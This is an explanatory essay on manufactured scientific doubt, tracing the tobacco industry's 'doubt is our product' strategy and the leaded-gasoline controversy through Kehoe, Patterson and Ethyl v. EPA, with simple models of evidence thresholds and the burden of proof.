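# Manufactured doubt campaigns and how they stall cautious decision-makers

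## How scientific doubt can hold up a decision

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that an interested party deliberately creates, magnifies or prolongs to prevent or delay a decision. Makers of leaded gasoline relied on it from the 1920s. Cigarette companies, producers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the refrigerant and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer) and fossil-fuel companies did so later in the century. In each case an authority, usually a legislature or a government agency, had to decide whether to restrict a product, which stayed on sale in the meantime. The companies only had to keep the evidence of harm weaker than what the decision-maker wanted before acting, without having to prove the product safe. This history also applies to automated systems that engineers now build to decline to act, or to leave things as they are, when they are too unsure.

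### The 1969 memo

The most quoted description of the method comes from the "Smoking and Health Proposal", a nine-page cigarette-company document from 1969. "Doubt is our product," it says, "since it is the best means of competing" with the "body of fact" about smoking and disease that the public had absorbed. Doubt would also establish a controversy, which would let the company put its own version of the facts before people.

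SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, an entry in a wiki about corporate public relations, describes a fairly modest plan to print defensive editorial text inside cigarette advertisements. The company later developed such advertisements for its KOOL brand and tested the copy on focus groups. SourceWatch guesses that Robert A. Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor, wrote the proposal with help from colleagues. It bases this on a neighbouring memo in which John W. Burgard, the executive vice president for sales and public relations, ordered the project.

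Archival references point to Brown & Williamson as the source of the memo, though some accounts credit R. J. Reynolds. SourceWatch places it in the Brown & Williamson collection of the Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco, with serial numbers 690010951 to 690010959. *Conspiring to Fight Science*, a page on a Trinity College website, also cites the company's records.

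SourceWatch also prints four "objectives" from an adjacent document, which are easy to mistake for part of the memo. The first was to rid millions of minds of the "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer. That goal is much more ambitious than creating doubt, since people who are merely unsure still think that cigarettes may well be deadly. But doubt could be enough for the company's purposes.

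### Defaults, thresholds and the burden of proof

How doubt can hold up a decision depends on the default, meaning what happens if nobody decides anything. A product already in the shops stays there by default, while a new medicine generally stays off the market until a regulator approves it.

The decision-maker also has an evidence threshold, which is the strength of evidence they require before they depart from the default. Sometimes a statute sets this threshold, and sometimes it is only an unwritten habit. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. It usually falls on whoever wants to depart from the default, so inconclusive evidence usually favors the maker of an existing product.

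Decision paralysis means staying with the default because the evidence falls short of the threshold for acting, even though acting would be better given the evidence available. Slowness alone is not paralysis, since an official who waits because the evidence is thin and action is expensive may be right to do so.

A related phrase, "paralysis by analysis", describes the tactic of insisting on more and more data in order to avoid acting. In *Merchants of Doubt*, their history of several manufactured doubt campaigns, Oreskes and Conway (2010) report that public health officials accused James Tozzi, an administrator in the Reagan administration's budget office, of perfecting it. Tozzi had resisted the evidence that aspirin causes Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness in children. An official who uses this tactic is treating the evidence threshold as a pretext, but manufactured doubt can also stop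 an official who applies the threshold sincerely.

### Ordinary doubt and the manufactured kind

Scientists raise doubts all the time, and they should. *Environment and cancer*, an introduction to a collection in memory of the cancer researcher Lorenzo Tomatis, reports that in the 1950s many scientists refused to accept the evidence against smoking because it was "only statistical". Nobody had run randomised trials on people, and supporting animal experiments were missing. These scientists required very strong evidence and turned out to be wrong, but where their reasons were scientific, this was still ordinary doubt.

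Suppose a cigarette company pays to reprint scientists' objections in order to hold off a warning label. Reprinting the objections doesn't change what they say or whether they are true, but the reprint is manufactured doubt because of who is circulating it and why. Oreskes and Conway similarly write that the tobacco industry's key insight was that a company could use normal scientific uncertainty to undermine the standing of actual scientific knowledge.

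A campaign can manufacture doubt using only accurate statements. One way is selective sharing, which means passing on only the genuine, independent studies that favour one's side. Biased production goes further, because the interested party runs or funds studies itself and publishes only the favourable ones. Emphasis can also create doubt. *The disinformation playbook* (Reed, Hendlin, Desikan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the indoor tanning industry, which stressed the real importance of vitamin D while questioning the link between ultraviolet light and skin cancer. In 2015 the American Suntanning Association reported that it had successfully lobbied the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to take down a statement linking sunbeds to a 75% increase in melanoma risk.

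Not everybody draws the line in this place. Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, define manufactured doubt as the deliberate alteration and misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda. They compared the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed climate science, together with scientists associated with it. Across the five they counted 28 tactics, of which all five groups had used five:

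- attacking the design of unfavourable studies
- recruiting reputable supporters
- misrepresenting data
- using hyperbolic language
- influencing government

An earlier review of the same cases, *Distract, delay, disrupt* (2019), has a looser definition, under which the party obscures harm "by manipulating science".

Taken literally, a definition based on misrepresentation would miss a campaign that quoted only accurate studies. The gap is smaller in practice because Goldberg and Vandenberg count cherry-picking as misrepresentation. Defining manufactured doubt by its producer and purpose avoids the problem, but purpose is hard to see, and Goldberg and Vandenberg concede that it is not always possible to determine an organisation's intent. Internal papers like the 1969 memo are therefore very useful evidence. Without them, an outsider sees only a company asking for more research, which a careful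 scientist would also do.

Interested parties can also produce uncertainty without disputing any study. *Silicosis history* (2026), an article on the lung disease that miners and stonecutters get from silica dust, traces the pattern to a 1930 conference in Johannesburg. Influenced by industry physicians, the participants narrowed the definition of the disease for which workers could claim compensation, which made it harder for a sick miner to show that his illness qualified.

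### Ten against a hundred

A small calculation shows how little doubt a campaign may need. Suppose a hazard is real with probability *p*. If it is real and nobody acts, it will cost 100. Preventing it costs 10 and always works, but that money is wasted if the hazard isn't real. The expected cost of waiting is 100 × *p* and the cost of acting is always 10, so acting is better whenever *p* exceeds 0.1.

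Consider two officials. One follows that rule. The other wants to be 95% sure before doing anything.

| Probability that the hazard is real | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of acting | Official with threshold 0.1 | Official with threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 96 | 10 | acts | acts |
| 0.90 | 90 | 10 | acts | waits |
| 0.05 | 5 | 10 | waits | waits |

At *p* = 0.90 the second official waits, expecting to lose 90 in order to save 10, which is decision paralysis. A campaign that lowers *p* from 0.96 to 0.90 stops this official from acting but doesn't change the first one's decision, even though both have heard the same arguments and still think the hazard is very probably real.

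The difference looks larger still in odds. A probability of 0.96 means odds of 24 to 1 that the hazard is real, and 0.90 means 9 to 1. A single ambiguous study might lower the odds that far, since its results need only be about 2.7 times as likely if the hazard is imaginary as if it is real. To bring the first official down to 0.1, the campaign would need evidence 216 times as likely if the hazard is imaginary as if it is real. When the hazard is real, honest evidence that strong will hardly ever turn up.

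A threshold of 0.95 is not absurd in itself. It would be the right one if prevention cost 95 instead of 10. The second official's mistake is to apply it here. This is a demand for certainty: an evidence threshold set far above what the costs of the two possible errors justify. (The 0.95 is a probability that the hazard is real. The 95% confidence level of statistical tests is a different quantity, which describes how often a method would go wrong over many uses.)

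A campaign can also raise the threshold without changing *p*. If the second official comes to require 99%, a probability of 0.96 is no longer enough, even though nobody has learned anything new about the hazard. British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco International seem to have attempted something like this when the UK government consulted on standardised cigarette packs. According to *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*, an analysis of their submissions, the companies judged published studies against "unrealistic and perfectionist criteria". Gilbert (2009), reviewing the epidemiologist David Michaels's book *Doubt Is Their Product*, writes more generally that business interests press for every last bit of uncertainty to be explored before any policy decision, "demanding proof rather than precaution".

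The example leaves out one advantage of waiting, which is that officials can learn more. Suppose a study due in a year will settle whether the hazard is real, and a real hazard does 5 of its 100 in damage during that year. Acting now costs 10. Waiting for the study costs 15 if the hazard is real (5 in damage, then 10 for prevention) and nothing if it is not. At *p* = 0.5 the expected cost of waiting is 7.5, so the official should wait. At *p* = 0.90 it is 13.5, so the official should act now. "More research first" can therefore be good advice if the research settles the question. If an interested party can make sure that each new study is disputed, an official at *p* = 0.5 who keeps waiting expects to lose 50 instead of 7.5.

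Real officials may also lack a single number for *p* and have only a range, which makes some of them more hesitant still.

### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science use the term inductive risk for the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis outright, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be, he argued, depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

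The 10-against-100 rule is a special case of a more general rule. If a false alarm costs *F* and a missed hazard costs *M* more than prevention would have, acting is better when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). In the example, *F* is 10 and *M* is 90, so the threshold is again 0.1. Evidence about the hazard affects only *p*, while the threshold depends on costs that someone has to judge.

Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists can report the probability and let the official choose the threshold. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability also means accepting a claim, namely that the probability is such-and-such. Heather Douglas gave the argument more practical force in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by pointing out that scientists make risky judgements long before they have a probability to report. In one of her cases, three sets of pathologists examined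 slides of liver tissue between 1978 and 1990, all from the same rat experiment on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. They disagreed about how many of the animals had tumours. Calling a borderline slide benign makes a missed hazard more likely, and calling it malignant makes a false alarm more likely. If Douglas is right, the number that reaches the official already reflects somebody's view of those errors. An interested party can then influence the decision by influencing how the slides are classified, well before anyone argues about regulation.

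The precautionary principle is the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible harm. Stronger versions also shift the burden of proof to whoever wants to introduce or keep the hazard, who must show that it is acceptably safe.

The weaker version rules out demanding certainty but sets no threshold. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely and can lead to health-protective actions* applies it to people who review evidence, advising them to document uncertainties and data gaps without letting these delay protection. Precaution can also go wrong, as when an official in the example acts at *p* = 0.05 and spends 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5. *Environment and cancer* notes that some environmental groups hold that nobody should be exposed to hazardous agents at all, which raises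 the question of what counts as a hazard.

### Why delay is worth paying for

In 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' trade association, wrote a memo to the Institute's president reviewing nearly twenty years of the industry's defence. He said it had always been a "holding strategy", and that its first element was "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch reproduces the passage.

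A company can profit from delaying a ban on its product even if it is certain that the evidence will eventually lead to one. Suppose it earns 5 a year from the product and spends 1 a year keeping the question of its safety open. Each year of delay leaves it 4 better off than a ban would have. Other people bear the damage, which does not enter the company's calculation unless a court later makes the company pay for it.

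Whether doubt helps a company depends on what happens by default while a decision is pending. If the same company wanted to launch a new medicine that regulators had not yet approved, every year of doubt would cost it a year of sales, so it would have good reason to pay for studies that could settle the matter.

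## Leaded gasoline and the burden of proof

Leaded gasoline went on sale in the United States on 1 February 1923, and no law required anyone to approve it first. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors had discovered that a small dose of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped engine "knock", in which fuel explodes at the wrong moment and wastes power. General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and DuPont brought the additive to market, and sales would then continue unless someone intervened to stop them.

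The chemist William Mansfield Clark had already warned the Public Health Service in an October 1922 memorandum that the additive might be "a serious menace to the public health", according to *A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), a history drawn from government archives. The director of the Service's chemistry division opposed an investigation, arguing that it might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont about the danger, Midgley answered that the question had received "very serious consideration" but that nobody had collected any experimental data.

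### Bayway and the Bureau of Mines

Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five men died at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, where 49 workers processed concentrated tetraethyl lead. Another 35 suffered tremors, palsies, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. One supervisor suggested to reporters that the men had gone insane from overwork. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded gasoline.

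By then General Motors was paying the US Bureau of Mines to study whether exhaust from leaded gasoline was dangerous, and Rosner and Markowitz trace how the contract changed. In September 1923 the company asked the Bureau not to give the press progress reports. By June 1924 it had won the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the new Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors had helped set up to sell the additive, asked for "approval" as well, and the Bureau agreed. The power to veto publication lets a sponsor engage in biased production, whether or not Ethyl ever used it.

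The Bureau released its preliminary findings the day after the fifth Bayway death. The *New York Times* headline read "No Peril to Public Seen in Ethyl Gas." Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, wrote to the Bureau's lead investigator that the report was "inadequate" as a study of an important health problem. Others objected to the funding.

### One day in May 1925

The companies suspended sales on 5 May 1925. On 20 May Cumming brought manufacturers, scientists, health officials and trade unionists together in Washington. The transcript survives as the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a conference* (1925). Cumming opened by saying that he had no legal power over the product, even if it turned out to be harmful. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, pointed out that if gasoline were a food, the government would have full authority over it. The critics were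 therefore at a disadvantage before anyone discussed evidence, because the manufacturers did not have to satisfy any official.

Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would stretch the nation's petroleum. He said "not fears but facts" should decide the matter. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician whom General Motors had hired the year before, promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, the company would stop distributing leaded gasoline "from that moment". M. de M. Touart, who had treated men from Bayway, wanted the opposite rule, with the fuel kept off the market "until it is conclusively shown that it is not poisonous".

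Taken literally, Touart's standard was as hard to meet as Kehoe's, because nobody can show conclusively that a substance never harms anyone. Given the evidence available in 1925, the fuel would have gone back on sale under Kehoe's rule but stayed off the market under Touart's.

The evidence was thin. Henderson calculated that a person on a busy street might inhale half a milligram of lead in ten hours, and he cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, had interviewed 170 people in Detroit who handled the fuel or its concentrate. Of the 137 who had spilled it on themselves or their clothes, only 16 reported any ill effects, all slight. Vaughan saw no grounds for a ban. David Edsall of Harvard had already dismissed such evidence, calling reports that nobody had been sick "negligible".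 Chronic lead poisoning often showed itself as vague ill health, which only careful examination would reveal.

An argument about Kehoe's control group mattered most in the long run. Kehoe had compared men who worked with leaded gasoline to controls recruited through an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had ever sold the fuel. His laboratory had finished the analyses for ten of the controls, and all ten were excreting lead. Joseph Aub of Harvard said that his own group found no lead in the excreta of normal people, and none in the bones of 19 out of 26 amputation patients. Edsall concluded that Kehoe had overlooked some exposure or made a technical error, and that the results "can not be accepted". Kehoe told the meeting that he did not regard his data as conclusive, but he later built a theory on the same observation that the controls excreted lead.

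### The committee and its unfinished work

The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, who were to report by January and spend only public money. They examined 252 men in Ohio: 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded gasoline, 57 who did not, and 61 men from two factories with serious exposure to lead dust. The longest exposure to leaded gasoline was about two years.

Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) concluded in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that proper regulations governed its distribution and use. They acknowledged that they had studied few people for a short time, and that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead led to poisoning or to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They wrote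 that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and asked for money from Congress so that the Surgeon General could continue it.

The committee had asked for a longer study that might have settled the question, so it would be unfair to call this decision paralysis. But the Public Health Service did not fund the study. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reports that the Service took Kehoe's advice that the work should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned". Sales resumed in June 1926. Kehoe carried out the follow-up for Ethyl, and in 1928 he reported that it had found no evidence of a hazard.

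The committee had found insufficient grounds for a ban, but newspapers widely reported that it had found leaded gasoline safe.

### Kehoe's rule

Kehoe went on to direct the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati while also serving as Ethyl's medical director. The lead industry built and equipped the laboratory, financed most of his research and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. Over the following decades he worked out a position that the historian Alan Loeb named the Kehoe rule. It has three parts:

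1. **Lead in the body is natural.** Kehoe gave volunteers measured exposures to lead and tracked how much they excreted. He concluded that intake and output usually come into balance, and that everyone carries a normal amount of lead.
2. **There is a safe level.** He reported that lead poisoning in young children did not occur below 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. From experiments in exposure chambers he put the safe concentration in air at about 100 micrograms per cubic metre.
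3. **Whoever alleges harm must show the data.** Until they do, sales continue.

The first two parts made the third very hard to satisfy. If everyone naturally carries lead, finding it in a city child proves nothing, and if poisoning begins only at 80 micrograms, a tired or slow child with 40 does not count as a case. A critic would have needed to show recognisable lead poisoning in the general public and trace it to exhaust, although people also took in lead from food and paint.

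Control over research then protected the rule from correction. Suppose the lead levels found on streets harm people, and a long study of children has a 50% chance of detecting the harm. If ten independent teams each ran such a study, the chance that all ten would miss it is less than one in a thousand. Now suppose a sponsor instead pays for ten short studies of healthy working men, each with a 5% chance of detecting the harm. All ten will miss it about 60% of the time. An official who hears only that "ten studies found no evidence of danger" can't tell these situations apart. The sponsor can create this impression by choosing which questions get studied, without falsifying or hiding anything.

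Kehoe was open about his position. In a letter to the university's president, he described his laboratory as "the only source of new information" on occupational and public health standards for lead. In 1966 he told a Senate subcommittee that the laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population, with money from the makers and distributors of lead additives.

Nriagu adds, following Loeb, that Ethyl could accept either answer. Either leaded gasoline was harmless and the company had been right, or it was harmful and proving so would take decades, with the public bearing the risk in the meantime. By the early 1970s American cars were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

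Governments sometimes acted against lead on the available evidence. By 1934, nine countries and the Australian state of Queensland had banned or restricted lead paint, according to *Round and Round It Goes*, a history of research on childhood lead poisoning. Lead paint is an imperfect comparison for gasoline, though, because it put children in hospital with acute poisoning that doctors could recognise.

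### Clair Patterson separates natural from typical

Clair Patterson was a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had used lead isotopes to date the Earth, and that work had taught him how easily stray lead contaminates a sample. In 1965 he published *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*. According to Caltech, the prevailing belief was that natural and industrial sources contributed roughly equal amounts of the lead people took in, and that the total was safe. Patterson argued that researchers had measured lead levels typical of an industrial country and called them natural.

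He used geochemistry to estimate how much lead would naturally reach air, food and people without mining and smelting. His figures contradicted most of Kehoe's account.

| | Kehoe | Patterson |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in people | A certain level is normal | Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount |
| Lead in air | Safe at about 100 micrograms per cubic metre | Naturally 0.0005 micrograms; above 1 in cities, a 2,000-fold rise |
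| Effects below clinical poisoning | None of concern below the toxic limit | Probably a continuum, including harm that doctors could not detect |

Kehoe's safe concentration of lead in air was 200,000 times Patterson's natural one. Americans typically had 10 to 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and Kehoe associated poisoning with a level of 80. That margin seemed comfortable if those typical levels were natural. But if industry had raised them a hundredfold, people had already come between an eighth and half of the way to the level Kehoe associated with poisoning.

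Patterson's finding also explained why the men from Columbus could not show what an unexposed body looks like. They had never bought leaded gasoline in their home city, but they were still exposed to industrial lead, as was everyone in the United States by the 1960s.

Patterson had removed the main reason for assuming that typical lead levels were safe, which weakened the case for leaving the whole burden of proof on the critics. He had not proved that those levels made people ill. He wrote that the average American was "being subjected to severe chronic lead insult", but this went beyond his measurements, and he had little clinical evidence.

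In June 1966 both men testified before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee on air and water pollution. Kehoe said there was "no reasonable basis for anxiety" about lead in the country's air. He thought scientists now understood lead poisoning well enough to remove it "from the realm of urgency". Patterson attacked the arrangement that had produced this confidence, in which public health agencies investigated a hazard jointly with the industry responsible for it. He called this a "direct abrogation and violation" of the agencies' duties. Asked what his figures meant, he answered that someone who wanted to sell lead additives would look at them differently from someone who wanted to guard public health. He was describing inductive risk, though he didn't use the term.

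The hearing record also includes a letter about Patterson's paper from Herbert Stokinger, a former chief of toxicology at the Public Health Service and a friend of Kehoe's. Nriagu reads the letter as a lament that the journal had published the paper. But in the passage Nriagu quotes, Stokinger concedes that the paper had provided the impetus for "a large and necessary program of investigation".

### What "will endanger" meant

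In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, Congress authorized the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control or prohibit any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973, after a court ordered it to decide within 30 days, EPA required refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Ethyl, DuPont and other companies sued.

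They won at first, when a three-judge panel set the rules aside two to one in December 1974. The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and reversed that result five to four in *Ethyl Corporation, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1976). The central question was how certain EPA had to be before it acted.

The companies argued that EPA needed proof of actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, disagreed based on the ordinary meaning of "endanger". He reasoned that to endanger people is to threaten them with harm, and that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it then misses it. A law against endangering people therefore lets an agency act before the harm occurs. He accepted EPA's reading of "will endanger" as "presents a significant risk of harm".

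Ethyl then argued for a weaker requirement, that the harm must at least be probable. Wright rejected this too. He wrote that danger combines probability with severity, so the public may be in danger from "a lesser risk of a greater harm". This is close to the rule of setting an evidence threshold by weighing the harm from missing a real danger against the harm from a false alarm. A fixed requirement of more than 50% probability would be too strict when the potential harm is grave. The majority's test for danger leaves out the harm from a false alarm, although Wright noted that EPA had ordered a gradual reduction and not a ban.

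The companies' last argument about the statute's meaning was that exhaust lead had to be dangerous "in and of itself" to be regulated. Wright replied with an example in which air alone would give someone a blood lead level of 30 micrograms, which is harmless by the court's figures, and food adds another 30. The total of 60 is a threat to health, but on Ethyl's reading no regulator could act against either source, because neither is dangerous alone. He compared the companies' approach to asking about the effect of the fifteenth sleeping pill in a suicide.

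Why let an agency act without proof? Wright gave practical reasons for thinking that proof might never come in time:

- The feared effects might take a lifetime of exposure to appear, and emissions had been at their current level for no more than 15 to 20 years.
- Everyone breathed the lead, so researchers could find no valid control group.
- People took in lead from several sources, which made it hard to isolate the effect of exhaust.
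- Nobody could decently poison volunteers to speed up the answer.

In these conditions, he wrote, "awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation". He also noted that the House of Representatives had wanted EPA to make "specific findings" from medical and scientific evidence before acting on health grounds, but Congress dropped that requirement from the final act. EPA could therefore draw conclusions from incomplete data and suspected relationships, though not from "hunches or wild guesses". The court only had to check that the agency had considered the evidence and had a rational basis for its decision, and it did not rule that exhaust lead was making people ill.

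Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who had written the panel opinion against EPA, dissented together with Judges Tamm and Robb, and Judge MacKinnon dissented separately. The Environmental Law Reporter, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975), summarised the panel's view that the statute required factual support and that EPA's rules were arbitrary and capricious. Wilkey thought EPA had to show that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies and that this amount was a significant hazard, though he did not insist that people must fall ill before an agency may act. He found the evidence for both too speculative. He reasoned that cars had burned leaded gasoline for fifty years, so if it endangered the public, the convincing proof would be harm that had already happened.

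Part of this objection still holds. If judges uphold any rational assessment of risk, an agency can impose large costs on weak evidence, and the companies it regulates will rarely win in court. The argument from fifty years of experience is much weaker. Fifty years without demonstrated harm is good evidence of safety only if someone was looking in a way that could have found the harm. For most of that time, the people looking worked for the industry and assumed that typical lead levels were normal.

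Other judges were moving in the majority's direction. In the same week as the panel's ruling, a federal court in New York upheld strict limits on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastics. The Environmental Law Reporter observed in a comment at the time, *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*, that the New York court had in effect made the industry prove that it could not meet the limits. In 1977 Congress settled the matter for air pollution by changing the test to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", the wording on which EPA later based its finding on greenhouse gases.

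### What happened when the lead came out

Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980* (1983) that Americans' average blood lead fell by 37% in four years, closely following the decline in leaded gasoline. This was strong evidence for the measurable contribution Wilkey had asked for. Decades of argument had not produced such evidence, and it became available because EPA reduced the lead without waiting for it.

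The drop was larger over a longer period. *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States* (1994), by James Pirkle and colleagues, compared national surveys from 1976–1980 and 1988–1991. Average blood lead in people aged 1 to 74 fell by 78%, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre. Among children aged 1 to 5, the share with 10 micrograms per decilitre or more fell from 85% to 5.5% for non-Hispanic white children and from 97.7% to 20.6% for non-Hispanic Black children. Pirkle and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the removal of lead from both gasoline and the solder in food cans, so gasoline does not account for all of it.

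*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) contrasts the two years it took to put lead into gasoline with the sixty it took to remove it. The United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles from 1 January 1996, but small piston-engined aircraft continued to use it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021.

Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben, in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022), combined blood surveys with records of leaded gasoline use to reconstruct childhood exposure for Americans alive in 2015. They estimated that more than 170 million of these Americans had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood, and that lead had lowered the population's IQ by a total of about 824 million points, an average of 2.6 per person. In a later study, the same researchers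 attributed about 151 million additional cases of mental disorder to childhood lead exposure.

These totals apply effects measured in much smaller groups to a whole population, and they include the effects of some lead from paint, pipes and food. They also do not directly measure the harm caused by delay, which depends on when one thinks officials should have acted. A ban in 1926 would have prevented nearly all exposure from gasoline, but the government's own experts found the evidence at the time insufficient. The case for acting after 1965 is much stronger, and much of the damage was still avoidable then. McFarland and colleagues found the largest losses, an average of 5.9 IQ points, among people born between 1966 and 1970.

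## Cigarettes and the call for more research

In 1950 two research teams reported that nearly all the men with lung cancer in their studies had been smokers. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published first, in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill followed four months later in Britain. Doll and Hill had worked without knowing of the American study, according to *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010*.

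Both teams ran case-control studies, in which researchers start with people who have a disease, find comparable people who don't, and ask both groups about their past habits. Doll and Hill compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 other patients of the same sex and similar age. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group. The odds that a man smoked were about 14 times as high in the lung cancer group (647 to 2) as in the comparison group (622 to 27).

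That figure is rough because it depends heavily on two men. The method also relies on memory, and patients who suspect that smoking made them ill might exaggerate how much they smoked. Doll and Hill had a good check on this. Some patients whom their interviewers had believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it, and these patients reported smoking habits like those of the comparison group.

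In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger painted cigarette tar onto the backs of mice, and 44% developed skin cancer. None of the mice that received only the solvent did. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes the "media frenzy" that followed. *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, had already alarmed the public with the article "Cancer by the Carton".

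Painting tar on a mouse's back is not the same as a person smoking, but faulty memories could not explain the experiment's result. An official in 1953 could reasonably have said that nobody had yet proved that smoking causes lung cancer and still have put a warning on cigarette packs, since a warning would have cost little and the disease was usually fatal.

### The Plaza Hotel and the "Frank Statement"

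In December 1953 the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with John W. Hill, whose firm Hill & Knowlton was the most influential public relations company in the country. Hill had given up smoking in the early 1940s for health reasons. According to Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, Hill and his staff rejected personal attacks on researchers and blanket assurances that cigarettes were safe. They also distrusted advertising, because everyone knows advertisers want to sell something, whereas scientists had a reputation for being disinterested. So they looked for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer, especially critics of statistical methods and people with other theories of what caused the disease.

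The first public result was a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which ran in more than 400 newspapers on 4 January 1954 and reached an estimated 43 million Americans. *TIRC Announced*, an archived transcription of the text, lists 14 tobacco companies and trade associations as sponsors.

The sponsors acknowledged that "doctors of professional standing" had run the mouse experiments. They then attributed four points to "distinguished authorities":

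- Research indicated many possible causes of lung cancer.
- The authorities did not agree on the cause.
- There was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes".
- The statistics could apply "with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life.

The first three points were defensible in 1954, particularly if "proof" means certainty, but the fourth was wrong. Doll and Hill's two groups of patients were in the same hospitals in the same city, so they shared most aspects of modern life. Anything both groups shared equally could not explain why only one group had lung cancer.

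The sponsors also said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and they promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". The promise gave smokers a reason to put off quitting, and legislators a reason to put off a bill, until a distinguished scientist had investigated the question.

### What the research committee paid for

Clarence Cook Little, a distinguished geneticist who had once led the forerunner of the American Cancer Society, became scientific director of the new Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, whose offices were one floor below the firm's in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. Little's associate director, Robert Hockett, came from a foundation that the sugar industry had set up in 1943 to fund research supporting its position.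 *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* suggests that Hockett was well placed to pass on what the sugar industry had learned.

One of the committee's first products was a pamphlet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, which it sent to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers in 1954. Weatherall and colleagues note that the pamphlet emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest, and they treat it as an example of selective sharing. A doctor who read only the pamphlet would learn that some scientists had doubts, but not how much evidence contradicted them.

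The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964 and kept giving grants until the late 1990s. When the US government later sued the cigarette companies for fraud, they defended this record in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005). By their count, the Council had spent over $300 million on 1,335 grants to nearly 1,200 scientists, who produced at least 6,400 publications. A board of outside scientists chose the grants, and the recipients could publish whatever they found. Some reported links between smoking and disease, and the Surgeon General's reports and a Food and Drug Administration document cited Council-funded work hundreds of times.

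Even if all of this is true, the programme could still have helped delay action through its choice of questions. Sheldon Sommers, one of Little's successors, testified in 1986 that relevance to smoking and health was not the primary factor in rating applications, and that scientific merit mattered at least as much. A board can follow that rule honestly and fund excellent work on the genetics and biology of cancer. Such work will lengthen the list of other possible causes, but hardly any of it will help a legislator decide whether to restrict cigarettes. The companies did not need the scientists they paid to doubt that smoking was harmful. A survey by Michael Cummings and colleagues, published in 1991, found that nearly all the responding scientists with Council grants believed that smoking causes serious and often fatal disease.

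The government charged that the Council had not funded independent research on the central question of whether smoking causes disease. The companies pointed out that Brandt, a government witness, had agreed under cross-examination that the Council and the companies' own product research eventually covered every area, with "different emphases". That was a real concession, but the emphasis of research affects whether it can settle the question.

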